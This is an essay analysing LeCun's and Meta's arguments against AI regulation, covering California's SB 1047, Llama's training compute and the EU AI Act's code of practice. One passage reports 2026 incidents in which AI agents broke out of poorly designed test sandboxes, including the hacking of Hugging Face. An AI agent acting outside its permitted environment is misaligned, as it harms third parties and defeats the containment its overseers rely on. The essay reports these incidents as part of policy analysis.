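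LeCun's defenders could reply that aviation regulators know from decades of experience how engines fail, and that AI evaluators have nothing comparable. The early history of jet travel partly supports them. The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952 with official approval. In 1954, two Comets broke up in the air because repeated pressurisation had cracked their cabins. Regulators had missed the flaw, and engineers learned about it from the crashes, much as LeCun's account would predict.

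LeCun wants both open weights and safety through gradual refinement, but open weights make gradual refinement work less well. The British authorities could ground the remaining Comets while investigators looked for the cause of the crashes, whereas nobody can withdraw the downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

He does sometimes include regulation when he compares AI to aircraft. In the talk that Digital Watch summarised, he expected AI to become safe as aeroplanes had, through careful engineering and regulation. In Seoul, according to Park, he said that developing AI was safer than building jets if proper safety standards were in place. Neither report says whether he wanted the law to enforce those standards, or who would check that they were met.

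LeCun expects the largest gain in safety to come from a new design. Speaking as a Meta vice-president at a World Economic Forum debate, he said that current AI was useful but "not very controllable". He wants to replace it with systems that pursue set objectives within built-in guardrails. This approach may be better, but in the meantime companies are releasing the less controllable models, which a testing law would cover.

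### Who would control AI

LeCun's argument about power holds however capable the models are, and it probably gets stronger as they improve. If a few companies own the best AI, everybody else must accept their prices, their rules and their models' biases. In the testimony, LeCun said that open models would give researchers and businesses tools they could not build themselves, and let many more people look for weaknesses. He has since put more emphasis on democracy. At the VivaTech trade fair in Paris in June 2026, he argued that people will get much of their information through AI assistants and that every assistant, like every newspaper, has biases, so a free society needs many assistants. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reported the talk.

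This is a good argument for open models, but it counts against a testing law only if the law would prevent many open releases. LeCun's critics thought SB 1047 would not. Bengio pointed out that the bill's shutdown duty covered only models still under the developer's control, an exception written with open-source developers in mind. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) included the scope of this duty, known as the "kill switch", among the provisions opponents had misdescribed.

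LeCun also told the Senate that not every model "can or should be open sourced". Someone therefore has to decide beforehand which models are too dangerous to release. Bengio wants a democratic process to balance the risks and benefits, rather than leaving this to whichever company is "most reckless or overconfident". At Meta, Zuckerberg made the decision on Llama 2. According to French Tech Journal, the leadership debated every week whether to open the model, and LeCun and the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, argued strongly in favour until Zuckerberg agreed. The public got a widely useful model. But if the aim is to stop a few people from controlling AI, it is uncomfortable that the supply of open models depended so heavily on one chief executive, who later chose to keep Muse Wonder on Meta's servers.

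LeCun also argued that rules on development would help the largest companies. In October 2023 he accused Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying" (Tech Newsday, *Meta's chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good*, 2023). He believed they were seeking regulatory capture, in which companies bend their industry's rules to their own advantage. He called the idea that only they could be trusted to develop AI safely "incredibly arrogant" (The Decoder, *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*). During the fight over SB 1047 he asked whether the bill would "spell the end of the Californian technology industry" and predicted that Meta would be fine but start-ups would die (Lovely, 2024).

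Compliance often costs small companies proportionately more, because a firm of ten people needs many of the same lawyers and documents as a firm of ten thousand. SB 1047 dealt with this by covering only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The threshold would not exempt every start-up. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). But a company that can spend $100 million on training one model can afford to test it. Bengio thought that legal duties would make competition fairer, since careful companies would no longer lose ground to less careful rivals.

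The accusation of regulatory capture does not fit the lobbying over SB 1047 very well. The Markup reported that Google, which owns Hassabis's company, told lawmakers the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. Anthropic also opposed it at first, and after amendments said only that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Companies trying to capture their regulator would presumably have been more supportive. Meta also had a commercial interest in fighting the bill, so suspicion about motives applies to both sides, and it doesn't help determine whether a particular model is dangerous.

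### After Meta

LeCun announced in a post on 19 November 2025 that he would leave Meta after 12 years (quoted in Channels TV, 2025). He had spent five of those years as founding director of FAIR, Meta's fundamental research laboratory, and seven as chief AI scientist (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup*). He left to found AMI Labs, which works on world models. According to French Tech Journal, he said he left because Meta had drawn FAIR into short-term work on its language models and there was talk of restricting what researchers could publish. He did not mention regulation. Meta planned to work with the new company (Bloomberg, *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup*, 2025), but his statements since leaving are not evidence of Meta's policy.

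LeCun has kept to most of his old positions. When the US government blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos 5 models in June 2026, he objected even though he often attacks Anthropic. Kitson (2026), in *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans*, quotes his summary as "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no". He conceded a little on secrecy in the conversation with Manyika, accepting that governments or companies could set a higher bar for publishing research for safety or geopolitical reasons, but he warned that secrecy would slow their own work.

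At VivaTech he also accused Anthropic of lobbying to make open source illegal, and in November 2026 he wrote that Amodei had always exaggerated the dangers for that purpose. Anthropic says it has never sought a ban (Faisal, 2026, *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*). LeCun was responding to a video from 2023 in which Amodei told Congress, correctly, that developers can neither monitor nor recall released weights.

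LeCun's reaction to the accidents of 2026 is harder to reconcile with his earlier case. In April he told an audience at Brown University that almost no AI agents could predict the results of their actions, and that this "might be dangerous". In October, asked about incidents such as the hacking of Hugging Face, he said he had "zero concerns" because they were "totally preventable". He told Forlini that the agents had done what people asked, but that the sandboxes (the closed environments meant to contain them) were "leaky and horribly designed". He added that many AI labs lacked a basic understanding of cybersecurity.

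He may well be right about the sandboxes. But The Decoder reported that in 2023 he objected to regulating research and development partly because it implied that developers were incompetent, reckless, self-destructive or evil. Three years later he called some of them incompetent himself. Governments usually regulate safety because careless companies cause preventable accidents that hurt other people. A law that covered only applications might not have applied here, since the agents were supposed to be confined to a test environment. A duty to test models before release would not have been enough either, unless it also set standards for the test environment.

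## Meta against California's SB 1047, 2024

Meta's official case against SB 1047 was narrower than LeCun's. Rob Sherman set it out in a five-page letter to Senator Scott Wiener in June 2024. He wrote that Meta shared Wiener's aim of developing the most capable models safely, but he objected to how the bill pursued it. He argued that the bill relied on standards that did not exist, gave open-source developers duties they could not meet, and added to a patchwork of rules. Meta also argued that developers would fear being held responsible for whatever other people did with their models.

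These objections are easier to check than LeCun's forecasts because most of them concern particular clauses. Those clauses changed considerably between February and August, so some objections that were fair in June were out of date by the time the bill passed.

### What the bill required

Wiener published an outline of the bill in September 2023 and introduced the bill the following February. The early version required a developer to decide whether its model qualified for a "positive safety determination", according to *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a summary by the law firm Foley & Lardner. A model qualified if the developer reasonably believed that it had no hazardous capability and would not come close to having one, even after later modifications.

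By early June the bill contained a similar provision, the "limited duty exemption", which freed a developer from most other duties if it could give that assurance before training the model. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a "perpetual catch-22", since nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, also found the provision confusing, and the committee's amendments removed it. Removing the exemption addressed the Chamber's objection but made the bill stricter, because every developer above the threshold now had to carry out the assessments.

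The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August and the Senate approved the amended version the next day. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined a new model as a "covered model" if its training took more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers) and cost more than $100 million in computing power at market prices. From 2027 a state agency could change the operations threshold, but only the legislature could change the cost threshold, apart from a yearly adjustment for inflation.

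Before training a model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol, the bill's name for a safety framework. The protocol had to describe how the company would test the model, how the tests would account for later modifications, and when the company would shut the model down. The developer had to publish a copy, with trade secrets and dangerous details removed, and send it to the state's Attorney General.

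Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model was "reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The developer had to record its tests in enough detail for an outsider to repeat them, and take reasonable care to add suitable safeguards. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

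The definition of critical harm contained a limited version of the marginal risk argument. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find in public sources "other than a covered model". A developer could therefore defend a release by showing that a textbook, a search engine or a smaller model gave the same information, but not by showing that another large developer had released an equally dangerous model. This wording would have prevented some of the gradual build-up of risk that OpenAI's researchers later warned about.

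The bill did not require any official to approve a model at any stage. The developer would choose the tests, run them and judge the results. Within 30 days after release, a senior executive would have to sign a statement of compliance for the Attorney General, and the company would have to report safety incidents within 72 hours of learning of them. The bill also created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with one seat for a member of the open-source community, but the board would approve regulations and guidance rather than models.

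From 2026, developers would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with the law, but the auditor would not have had to test the model. The June version would have required developers, from 2028, to get a certificate of compliance from an accredited private auditor before releasing a covered model. The final text started the audits two years earlier but dropped the certificate, so an audit could no longer delay a release.

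Under the bill, the Attorney General would enforce the duties in court. A violation that caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, could bring a fine of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, rising to 30 per cent for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the fine would be at most $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, plus damages.

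Wiener sometimes made these powers sound weaker than they were. In his *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), a letter to a start-up incubator and a venture capital firm, he wrote that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer had neglected its duties and a catastrophe had followed. But the bill's June version also allowed action over an imminent threat, and the final text listed injunctions as a remedy without requiring any harm, so a court could have stopped a release. The Attorney General might still have had trouble seeking an injunction in time, because the developer had to send its protocol before training but not its test results before launch.

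SB 1047 would have required developers to evaluate their own models before release, with an outside check on their compliance but no external evaluation of the models. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers at AI companies, a provision that Meta, Microsoft and Google barely mentioned in their long letters to lawmakers, according to The Markup.

### Whether the bill would have covered Llama

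Meta released its largest open-weight model of the time, Llama 3.1 405B, in July 2024, while the bill was before the Assembly. The model has 405 billion parameters, another word for weights, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations for each parameter and each token: about two to produce the model's prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights afterwards. The total is therefore:

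6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

That is 38 per cent of the bill's threshold, so SB 1047 would not have covered the model, whatever it cost to train. The bill also would not have covered the versions that hospitals and start-ups made by training Llama a little further, because its rules on altered models applied only to those derived from a covered model. Wiener wrote in July that no publicly released model had yet used 10^26 operations, and the Assembly committee thought in June that the most advanced ones used about a tenth of that.

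Meta could still expect the bill to apply before long, since a successor trained on the same data would have crossed the computing threshold at a little over a trillion parameters. Meta was therefore arguing about its future models. The bill would not have covered the Llama models that start-ups were already building on. The European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations was more relevant to those start-ups, because training Llama 3.1 405B had taken nearly four times that amount.

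### "Standards that don't exist"

Sherman accused Wiener of "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", as the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* reported. Sherman wrote that there were no benchmarks for the safety testing the bill required, and that companies and governments were still working out which ones to use.

This was a reasonable criticism of the June version, which required a developer to identify specific tests "sufficient to provide reasonable assurance" that neither the model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Because tests cannot rule out a dangerous ability, a careful company might have struggled to name any that were sufficient.

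In August Wiener changed the legal standard from reasonable assurance to reasonable care. Instead of vouching for the result, a developer would have had to act as a sensible company would in its position, and could have complied even if a good test missed something. The final text required a testing procedure that "takes reasonable care to evaluate" the risks. If a case came to court, the judge would have considered, among other things, whether the company's protocol was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of developers with similarly powerful models, so the practice of Meta's rivals would have served as a rough standard until official ones existed.

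Developers also had to "consider" industry best practices and guidance from bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops technical standards, but they did not have to follow them. *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply from the bill's supporters to critics in Congress, made this point and added that NIST had published guidance in July.

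Wiener gave his fullest answer on standards in August, when Representative Zoe Lofgren raised the same objection. In his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), he acknowledged that NIST's guidance was only a draft, but argued that legislators who waited for completely clear standards would never pass anything. He also repeated, as he had all summer, that the largest developers had already promised the White House they would test their models.

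Meta was one of those developers, even though it said nobody knew how to do what it had promised. It could partly defend this by arguing that nobody can sue over a vague voluntary promise, while a company facing a fine wants to know beforehand what will satisfy the court. But businesses face this kind of uncertainty all the time. Negligence law, for example, requires reasonable care without listing the tests that each product must pass. The August amendment met most of Sherman's objection, leaving doubt about how judges would decide the first few cases.

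### Open source and the "kill switch"

Sherman also complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". The most notorious was the duty to be capable of a "full shutdown", and its wording gave opponents some reason for alarm.

The text of 5 June defined a full shutdown as stopping the model, including all copies and derivatives, on every computer under the control of the original developer "or a person that operates a computing cluster". On its own, that definition could have included a copy of Llama that a start-up was running on a rented cloud server. A second sentence excluded copies obtained under a licence that was neither discretionary nor separately negotiated. This would probably have excluded most Llama users' copies, because those users all accept the same terms. But companies above the licence's 700-million-user limit need individual permission, so their copies might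 have stayed within the definition. The Chamber of Commerce rightly called the exclusions "unnecessarily difficult to interpret".

The Assembly committee rewrote the definition later that month to cover derivatives "controlled by a developer". Wiener told the venture capitalists on 1 July that it was now "crystal clear" that the duty ended once a model left the developer's possession. However, the committee's version still listed "a covered model" without saying who controlled it, so the limit was not entirely clear. The final text fixed this by covering the training of the model, "a covered model controlled by a developer" and derivatives under the same control. This answered the objection, because Meta would have needed to be able to switch off only its own copies, which it could already do.

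Other duties did extend to copies beyond the developer's control. The testing procedure had to evaluate whether derivatives posed an unreasonable risk. Before release, the developer had to take reasonable care to add safeguards that would prevent both the model and its derivatives from causing critical harm. It also had to take reasonable care to ensure, "to the extent reasonably possible", that investigators could trace such harm to the model responsible, which might be difficult for a copy on a private machine.

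OpenAI's gpt-oss study a year later suggests that the testing duty was realistic for a company of Meta's size. The duty to provide safeguards is harder to meet when users can remove them. A developer could leave dangerous material out of the training data, as OpenAI did with some biology material, and hope that it would be difficult to restore. If that failed and the risk remained unreasonable, the bill would have forbidden the company from releasing the weights, even though the same model might have been safe enough to run on its own servers.

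The amendments kept this restriction, and probably could not have removed it without defeating the bill's purpose. It applied only when an altered copy would create an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. A developer cannot take back released weights, and whether the restriction is an unrealistic obligation or a sensible precaution depends on how much importance one gives to that.

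### Responsibility for what other people do

Meta argued that developers would stop releasing models openly for fear of being held liable for every use other people made of them. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* explained that this worried start-ups because many could not afford to train their own models. Sherman similarly wrote that the bill would discourage "a key avenue for small businesses and startups to compete". Wiener answered, "It doesn't cover startups. It doesn't ban open sourcing." Both statements were correct, but neither addressed the possibility that a large developer would stop giving its models away.

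The disputed clause banned releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it or a derivative would "cause or materially enable a critical harm". The June version banned release if the model or a derivative "can cause or enable" such harm. The final wording was narrower, because almost any general tool can help a criminal in some small way. The final text also excluded harm caused by combining the model with other software if the model did not materially contribute to that harm.

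Wiener replied that people could already sue a developer of any size under existing law if its model contributed to an injury. His bill added a right to sue only for the Attorney General, and only over models above the threshold. This was a good answer to the start-ups but a less complete one to Meta, which would have faced the new liability in addition to the old.

Suppose Meta releases a covered Llama model, and a hospital modifies it so badly that it recommends wrong doses and three patients die. The families may have a claim under ordinary law, but SB 1047 does not apply because the deaths are not a "critical harm" as the bill defines it.

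Criminals might then remove the model's refusals for a few hundred dollars and use the model to attack a power grid, causing $600 million of damage. The Attorney General would ask whether Meta had tested for this kind of alteration and taken reasonable care in responding to the results. If it had, Meta would not have broken the law, despite the harm. If Meta had skipped the tests, it could face a fine and a claim for damages.

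Finally, a foreign company spends $40 million and 4 × 10^25 operations training the model to hack. The bill treats the result as a new covered model and the foreign company as its developer, so most of the responsibility moves to that company.

For further training, the threshold was 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million. The operations figure was very high, about four-fifths of the computing used to train Llama 3.1 405B. The version of the bill that the Assembly committee was amending in June required a developer to guarantee its model's safety against further training that used almost a third as much computing as the minimum for a covered model. The committee wrote that it was "not clear that this is possible". It noted that a model's behaviour can begin to change after 50 to 100 new examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, while leaked figures suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion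 tokens. Its solution was to let regulators revise the threshold from 2027.

This was the strongest part of Meta's case, though the change to reasonable care weakened it. Meta would no longer have had to guarantee anything about altered models, but it would still have had to consider what a well-funded stranger might do. The final definition of a derivative also contained what looks like a mistake. Read literally, it covered copies with further training only if that training cost more than $10 million, which would leave out the cheap alterations that people make most often. This would have made little difference, because the developer's tests had to allow for any later modification, including the removal of safeguards.

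Another clause would have voided any contract term that shifted liability for breaking the law onto users in return for access to a model. This would have directly affected Meta's licence, under which users promise to cover Meta's losses. Meta could still have relied on that promise in ordinary disputes, but not to pass on the cost of its own failure to test.

Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the software company Databricks, predicted that if the bill passed, open models from overseas, probably China, would overtake American ones within a year. The bill never took effect, yet a year later all the rival open-weight models that OpenAI compared with gpt-oss in biology were Chinese. American open models evidently had other problems, though the law might still have done damage.

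### A state law or a federal one

Sherman also warned in the letter, which the European Audiovisual Observatory quotes, that the bill would "introduce regulatory fragmentation". If California, New York and Texas each wrote their own rules for testing AI models, a developer of either hosted or open-weight models might have to run three sets of tests and file three sets of reports on the same model.

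This problem came from the bill's reach rather than any single clause, because a developer doing business in California would have had to comply wherever it was based. The bill provided that it "does not apply to the extent that it is preempted by federal law", so Congress could have replaced it at any time. The final text also required the state's guidance and its rules for auditors to be consistent with guidance from NIST and the US AI Safety Institute, the federal body that later became CAISI.

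Wiener replied that Congress was not going to act, so without a state law there would be no law for at least some years. He told Lofgren that, apart from a ban on TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology law since "computers used floppy disks". California had already legislated on data privacy and net neutrality while Congress debated them.

The August amendments simplified the state's role by dropping the proposed Frontier Model Division, an office that would have received developers' safety documents. They could not have met the objection, since any state law adds to the sets of rules developers might have to follow. The objection's strength depended on whether other states would pass conflicting laws and whether Congress would pass a good one. It was a respectable argument for federal legislation, but in 2024 following it would in effect have meant waiting for Congress to act.

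### Critics without Llama to protect

Meta had an obvious commercial interest in opposing the bill, but other organisations also criticised it. On 8 August, Mozilla, whose foundation owns the maker of the Firefox browser, wrote to Wiener with the non-profit research group EleutherAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face. They supported the goal of responsible AI development but said that the bill needed changes "so that it does not harm the open-source community" (Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face, 2024). Hugging Face also had a commercial interest, since its business depends on people sharing models, but Mozilla and EleutherAI had much less to gain.

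Mozilla still objected to SB 1047 after the August amendments. When the bill went to Governor Gavin Newsom, Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) asked him to consider the "serious harm" it might do to open source and to pursue alternatives that addressed "concrete AI risks". Russell Wald, deputy director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, said in the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024) that the changes looked "more about optics than substance" and did little for universities and open-source developers.

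Lofgren was the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee and represented San Jose, in Silicon Valley. Her letter of 7 August made several of the same points as Sherman's (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She wrote that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy" and that the necessary standards and evaluations did not exist. She expected developers to stop releasing open models if the law held them liable for other people's misuse, and cited NTIA's advice against restricting such models for now.

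She also had her own objection, that the bill paid too much attention to hypothetical catastrophes and too little to discrimination, deepfakes and lost jobs, which were already hurting people. Wiener replied that California usually deals with such problems in separate bills, listed nine of those bills, and said that some of SB 1047's corporate opponents were fighting them too.

Lofgren's letter was weaker on the bill's text. She wrote that developers would have to add kill switches that could turn off an AI system at any time, and that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that might vanish. The Assembly committee had addressed this in June, although its wording still had the gap about control. She also wrote that firms would have to "adhere" to guidance that the bill only required them to consider. As evidence that companies would withhold models from California, she cited Meta's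 recent decision not to release its multimodal models in Europe. This was a real example of a company avoiding strict rules, but Meta was leading the campaign against the bill and could not easily stop doing business in its home state.

Eight California members of the House, including Lofgren, wrote to Newsom on 15 August, urging him to veto the bill if it passed. Four days later another letter, also published by House Science Committee Democrats, was sent to the Assembly's speaker. It said the amendments provided "additional flexibility and clarity" but that there were "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill".

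These critics worried about the bill's effect on open models even though they owned none. Their agreement with Meta supports the general worry more than it supports Meta's particular claims, some of which the drafters had already dealt with. Mozilla and Lofgren also wanted the authorities to address other dangers from AI, so they were not simply asking California to leave the industry alone.

### The final text and the veto

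Meta never supported the bill. Kevin McKinley, its state policy manager, told the Los Angeles Times' editorial board in August that the company agreed with the goals Wiener described but remained concerned about innovation, "particularly on open source innovation". He called SB 1047 "actually a really hard bill to red line and fix". He spoke a week before the main August amendments, which Meta later declined to discuss with the newspaper.

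McKinley's remark suggests that Meta objected to the bill's basic design, in which a developer answers to a court for how carefully it considered the dangers of its own model and of other people's versions of it. Better drafting could not have changed that design, but it did remove the duties that nobody could have met. Meta did not comment on these changes, so it is difficult to tell how much they mattered to the company.

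Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September and gave two main reasons in his veto message (Newsom, 2024). The first was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The second was that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model, without considering whether the system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

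The first reason has some support in the bill's text. Starting in 2027, regulators could have lowered the computing threshold, but they could not have changed the $100 million minimum training cost, so a dangerous model that was cheap to train would have stayed outside the law. The Assembly committee had warned of this. But it is a better reason to extend the bill to more models than to have no such law.

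The second reason resembles LeCun's preference for regulating applications and has the same weakness, since attackers can conceal what they are doing. The bill was also more targeted than Newsom implied, because its standards addressed a model's potential for critical harm and did not regulate functions such as summarising an email.

Newsom adopted little of Sherman's letter and did not mention open-source models. He came closest to the letter's position on missing standards, writing that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science" and pointing to guidance that the US AI Safety Institute was still developing. He sided with Wiener on fragmentation, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. He also agreed that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting, and that companies must adopt safety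 protocols.

Newsom vetoed the bill, as Meta wanted, but mostly for reasons other than Meta's. He then set up a working group of experts to propose a framework for regulating frontier models, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill Wiener introduced the following year.

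## Meta and the European Union's code of practice, 2025 and 2026

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the European Union already had a law that would require developers to test their most powerful models. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began to apply a year later. In July 2025, Meta refused to sign the code of practice, a voluntary guide to meeting these binding duties. Meta still had to comply with the law, but it gave up one way of showing that it did.

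### What the AI Act requires

The Act regulates some uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, as well as general-purpose models themselves. The *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the European Commission, the EU's executive, interprets the rules for models. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

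The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Anyone who offers such a model in the EU must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for obeying copyright law, and publish a summary of the training material. A developer based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

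The Act places heavier duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", and presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Llama 3.1 405B took nearly four times that. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Because companies plan their computing budgets in advance, the notice can be due well before training ends.

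A developer can try to show that its model is not among the most advanced, despite the computing it used. The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason, because in its view a risk that needs safeguards is still a risk. But it does not treat "most advanced" as a fixed level, which could help Meta with its older Llama models, since newer models have overtaken them.

Article 55 of the Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against intruders. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Under the Act's preamble, developers should evaluate a model particularly before it first goes on the market, and the testing may be internal or external, as appropriate.

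EU law therefore requires some pre-release evaluation. The requirement applies at a computing threshold a tenth of SB 1047's, with no minimum training cost. As under the Californian bill, the developer can do the testing itself, and no official has to approve the model before release.

The Act exempts developers of open-source models without systemic risk from keeping technical documentation, supplying information to companies that build on them, and appointing a representative. None of these exemptions applies to a model with systemic risk. The copyright policy and the training summary are compulsory for all developers. The Act has no open-source exemption from Article 55, so Meta must test any model with systemic risk, even if it releases the model under an open-source licence.

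### Why Llama's licence does not qualify

To count as open source under the Act, a licence must let people freely access, use, modify and redistribute the model. In its guidelines, the Commission lists restrictions that disqualify a licence, including research-only terms, bans on redistribution, and "usage restrictions triggered by user scale thresholds". The guidelines don't name Llama, but the last item closely describes the 700-million-user clause in the Llama licence, which therefore doesn't qualify as open source on the Commission's reading.

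The multimodal models have a second problem, since their licence gives no rights to people who live in the EU. The acceptable use policy is probably easier to defend, because the Commission allows terms that forbid dangerous uses if the terms are proportionate and don't unfairly target particular users.

Meta could solve both problems by changing the licence, as it did when it released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0. It could also keep selling optional services alongside an open-source model, because the Commission objects only when people must pay, or view paid advertising, to get the model itself. A better licence would have made no difference for Llama 3.1 405B unless Meta had also persuaded the Commission that the model posed no systemic risk.

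The guidelines are more favourable to Meta on derivative models. The Commission treats anyone who modifies a model as the developer of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. For Llama 3.1 405B that is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, less than half the figure in SB 1047. Someone who can't find out or estimate how much computing the original took can instead use a fixed limit, which is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk. The Commission reasoned that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk.

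This addresses much of Meta's strongest complaint about the California bill, which was that Meta would have to consider what a well-funded third party might do to its model. Meta must still assess the risk from smaller changes, such as removing a model's refusals.

### When the code expects external evaluation

The code has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter deals with testing, and it applies only to models with systemic risk. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues were the main drafters of that chapter (*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025). Yoshua Bengio had supported SB 1047 while acknowledging that it let developers assess their own risks. The European chapter goes further than the bill did.

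A signatory promises to complete a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market. The assessment must always cover four risks: weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks, loss of human control over the model, and harmful manipulation of large groups or important decision-makers. The company promises to test the model itself and to have qualified external evaluators test it too. The evaluators must not depend on the company financially or take instructions from it about their conclusions.

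Under the code, evaluators should also get adequate access to the model, which may include its inner workings and a version with as few safeguards as possible. They also need enough computing power and time, and the drafters consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks and methods. The words "adequate" and "appropriate" leave a reluctant company some room to offer less than an evaluator would like.

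A signatory can do without external evaluators in two cases. One is when it has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. It must start the search early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. The search could easily fail in a field such as nuclear weapons, where few people have both knowledge of the subject and experience of testing AI.

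The other exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one. The existing model must either have been on the market before the code's publication or have gone through the full assessment, and the company must know enough about it to make the comparison. The new model must score at most negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks and must not create a materially different route to harm. The company must also know of no other difference, for example in the safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

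This is a stricter version of the marginal risk argument that Meta and other open-weight developers have used. Suppose Meta fully assesses a hosted model and then trains a smaller one that scores lower on every test. If Meta hosts the smaller model behind the same safeguards, it can probably skip the external evaluation. If it releases the weights, the safeguards on its servers no longer apply, and it has to show that their absence does not materially increase the risk. Meta might be able to show this for a model that scores far below the first, but probably not for an open-weight release of Muse Spark 1.1, which reached the company's "high risk" threshold before safeguards.

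A rival's model is harder to use for the comparison because the company needs all the information required to assess that model fully, and published weights alone may not provide it. Another weakness of the exception is that a model released before July 2025 can serve as the standard even if nobody outside its developer ever tested it.

The first draft of the code seemed to give governments a larger role in testing. The Decoder reported that it called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" by, for example, the AI Office (the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models) and suitable third parties. The final text calls for independent evaluators but does not give the AI Office that role, so by July 2025 Meta was being asked to give access to evaluators it could choose itself.

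### What the AI Office receives, and when

A signatory first sends the AI Office its safety framework, which sets out its general rules. It must confirm the framework at least two weeks before releasing a model and supply an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. The AI Office should therefore have the framework at least a week before the model comes out.

The report on the model itself contains the test results with random samples of the model's answers, the company's reasons for considering the risks acceptable, and any available reports from external evaluators. If there were no external evaluators, the company must explain which exception applied. The report is due only by the time companies "place a model on the market", so a company could send it on launch day. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business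 days late, as long as the company promptly sends a shorter one with its reasons for going ahead.

This timetable gives the AI Office little chance to use test results to stop a release. The company decides whether to go ahead, using criteria it has written and justified in its own framework. It has promised not to release the model if the risks are unacceptable by those criteria.

Some of the code's provisions on open weights also favor developers. After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, which they can do by making the weights available for download. A company no longer has to protect weights against theft once it has published them, and it never has to if its model is less capable than one that anyone can already download.

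Other provisions are harder on open-weight developers. Safeguards must withstand attackers who retrain the model and must suit the way the company plans to release it. The code lists not publishing the weights at first as one possible measure. If a model proves too dangerous, the signatory should restrict, withdraw or recall it "as necessary", which an open-weight developer can do only for copies it still controls. These terms don't forbid open weights, but they make a thorough assessment before release more important, for the same reason supporters of SB 1047 gave.

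### Kaplan's two claims

Joel Kaplan announced on 18 July 2025 that Meta would not sign the code. "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI," he wrote on LinkedIn, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). He objected that the code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also said the code could slow AI progress in Europe and affect European companies, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*.

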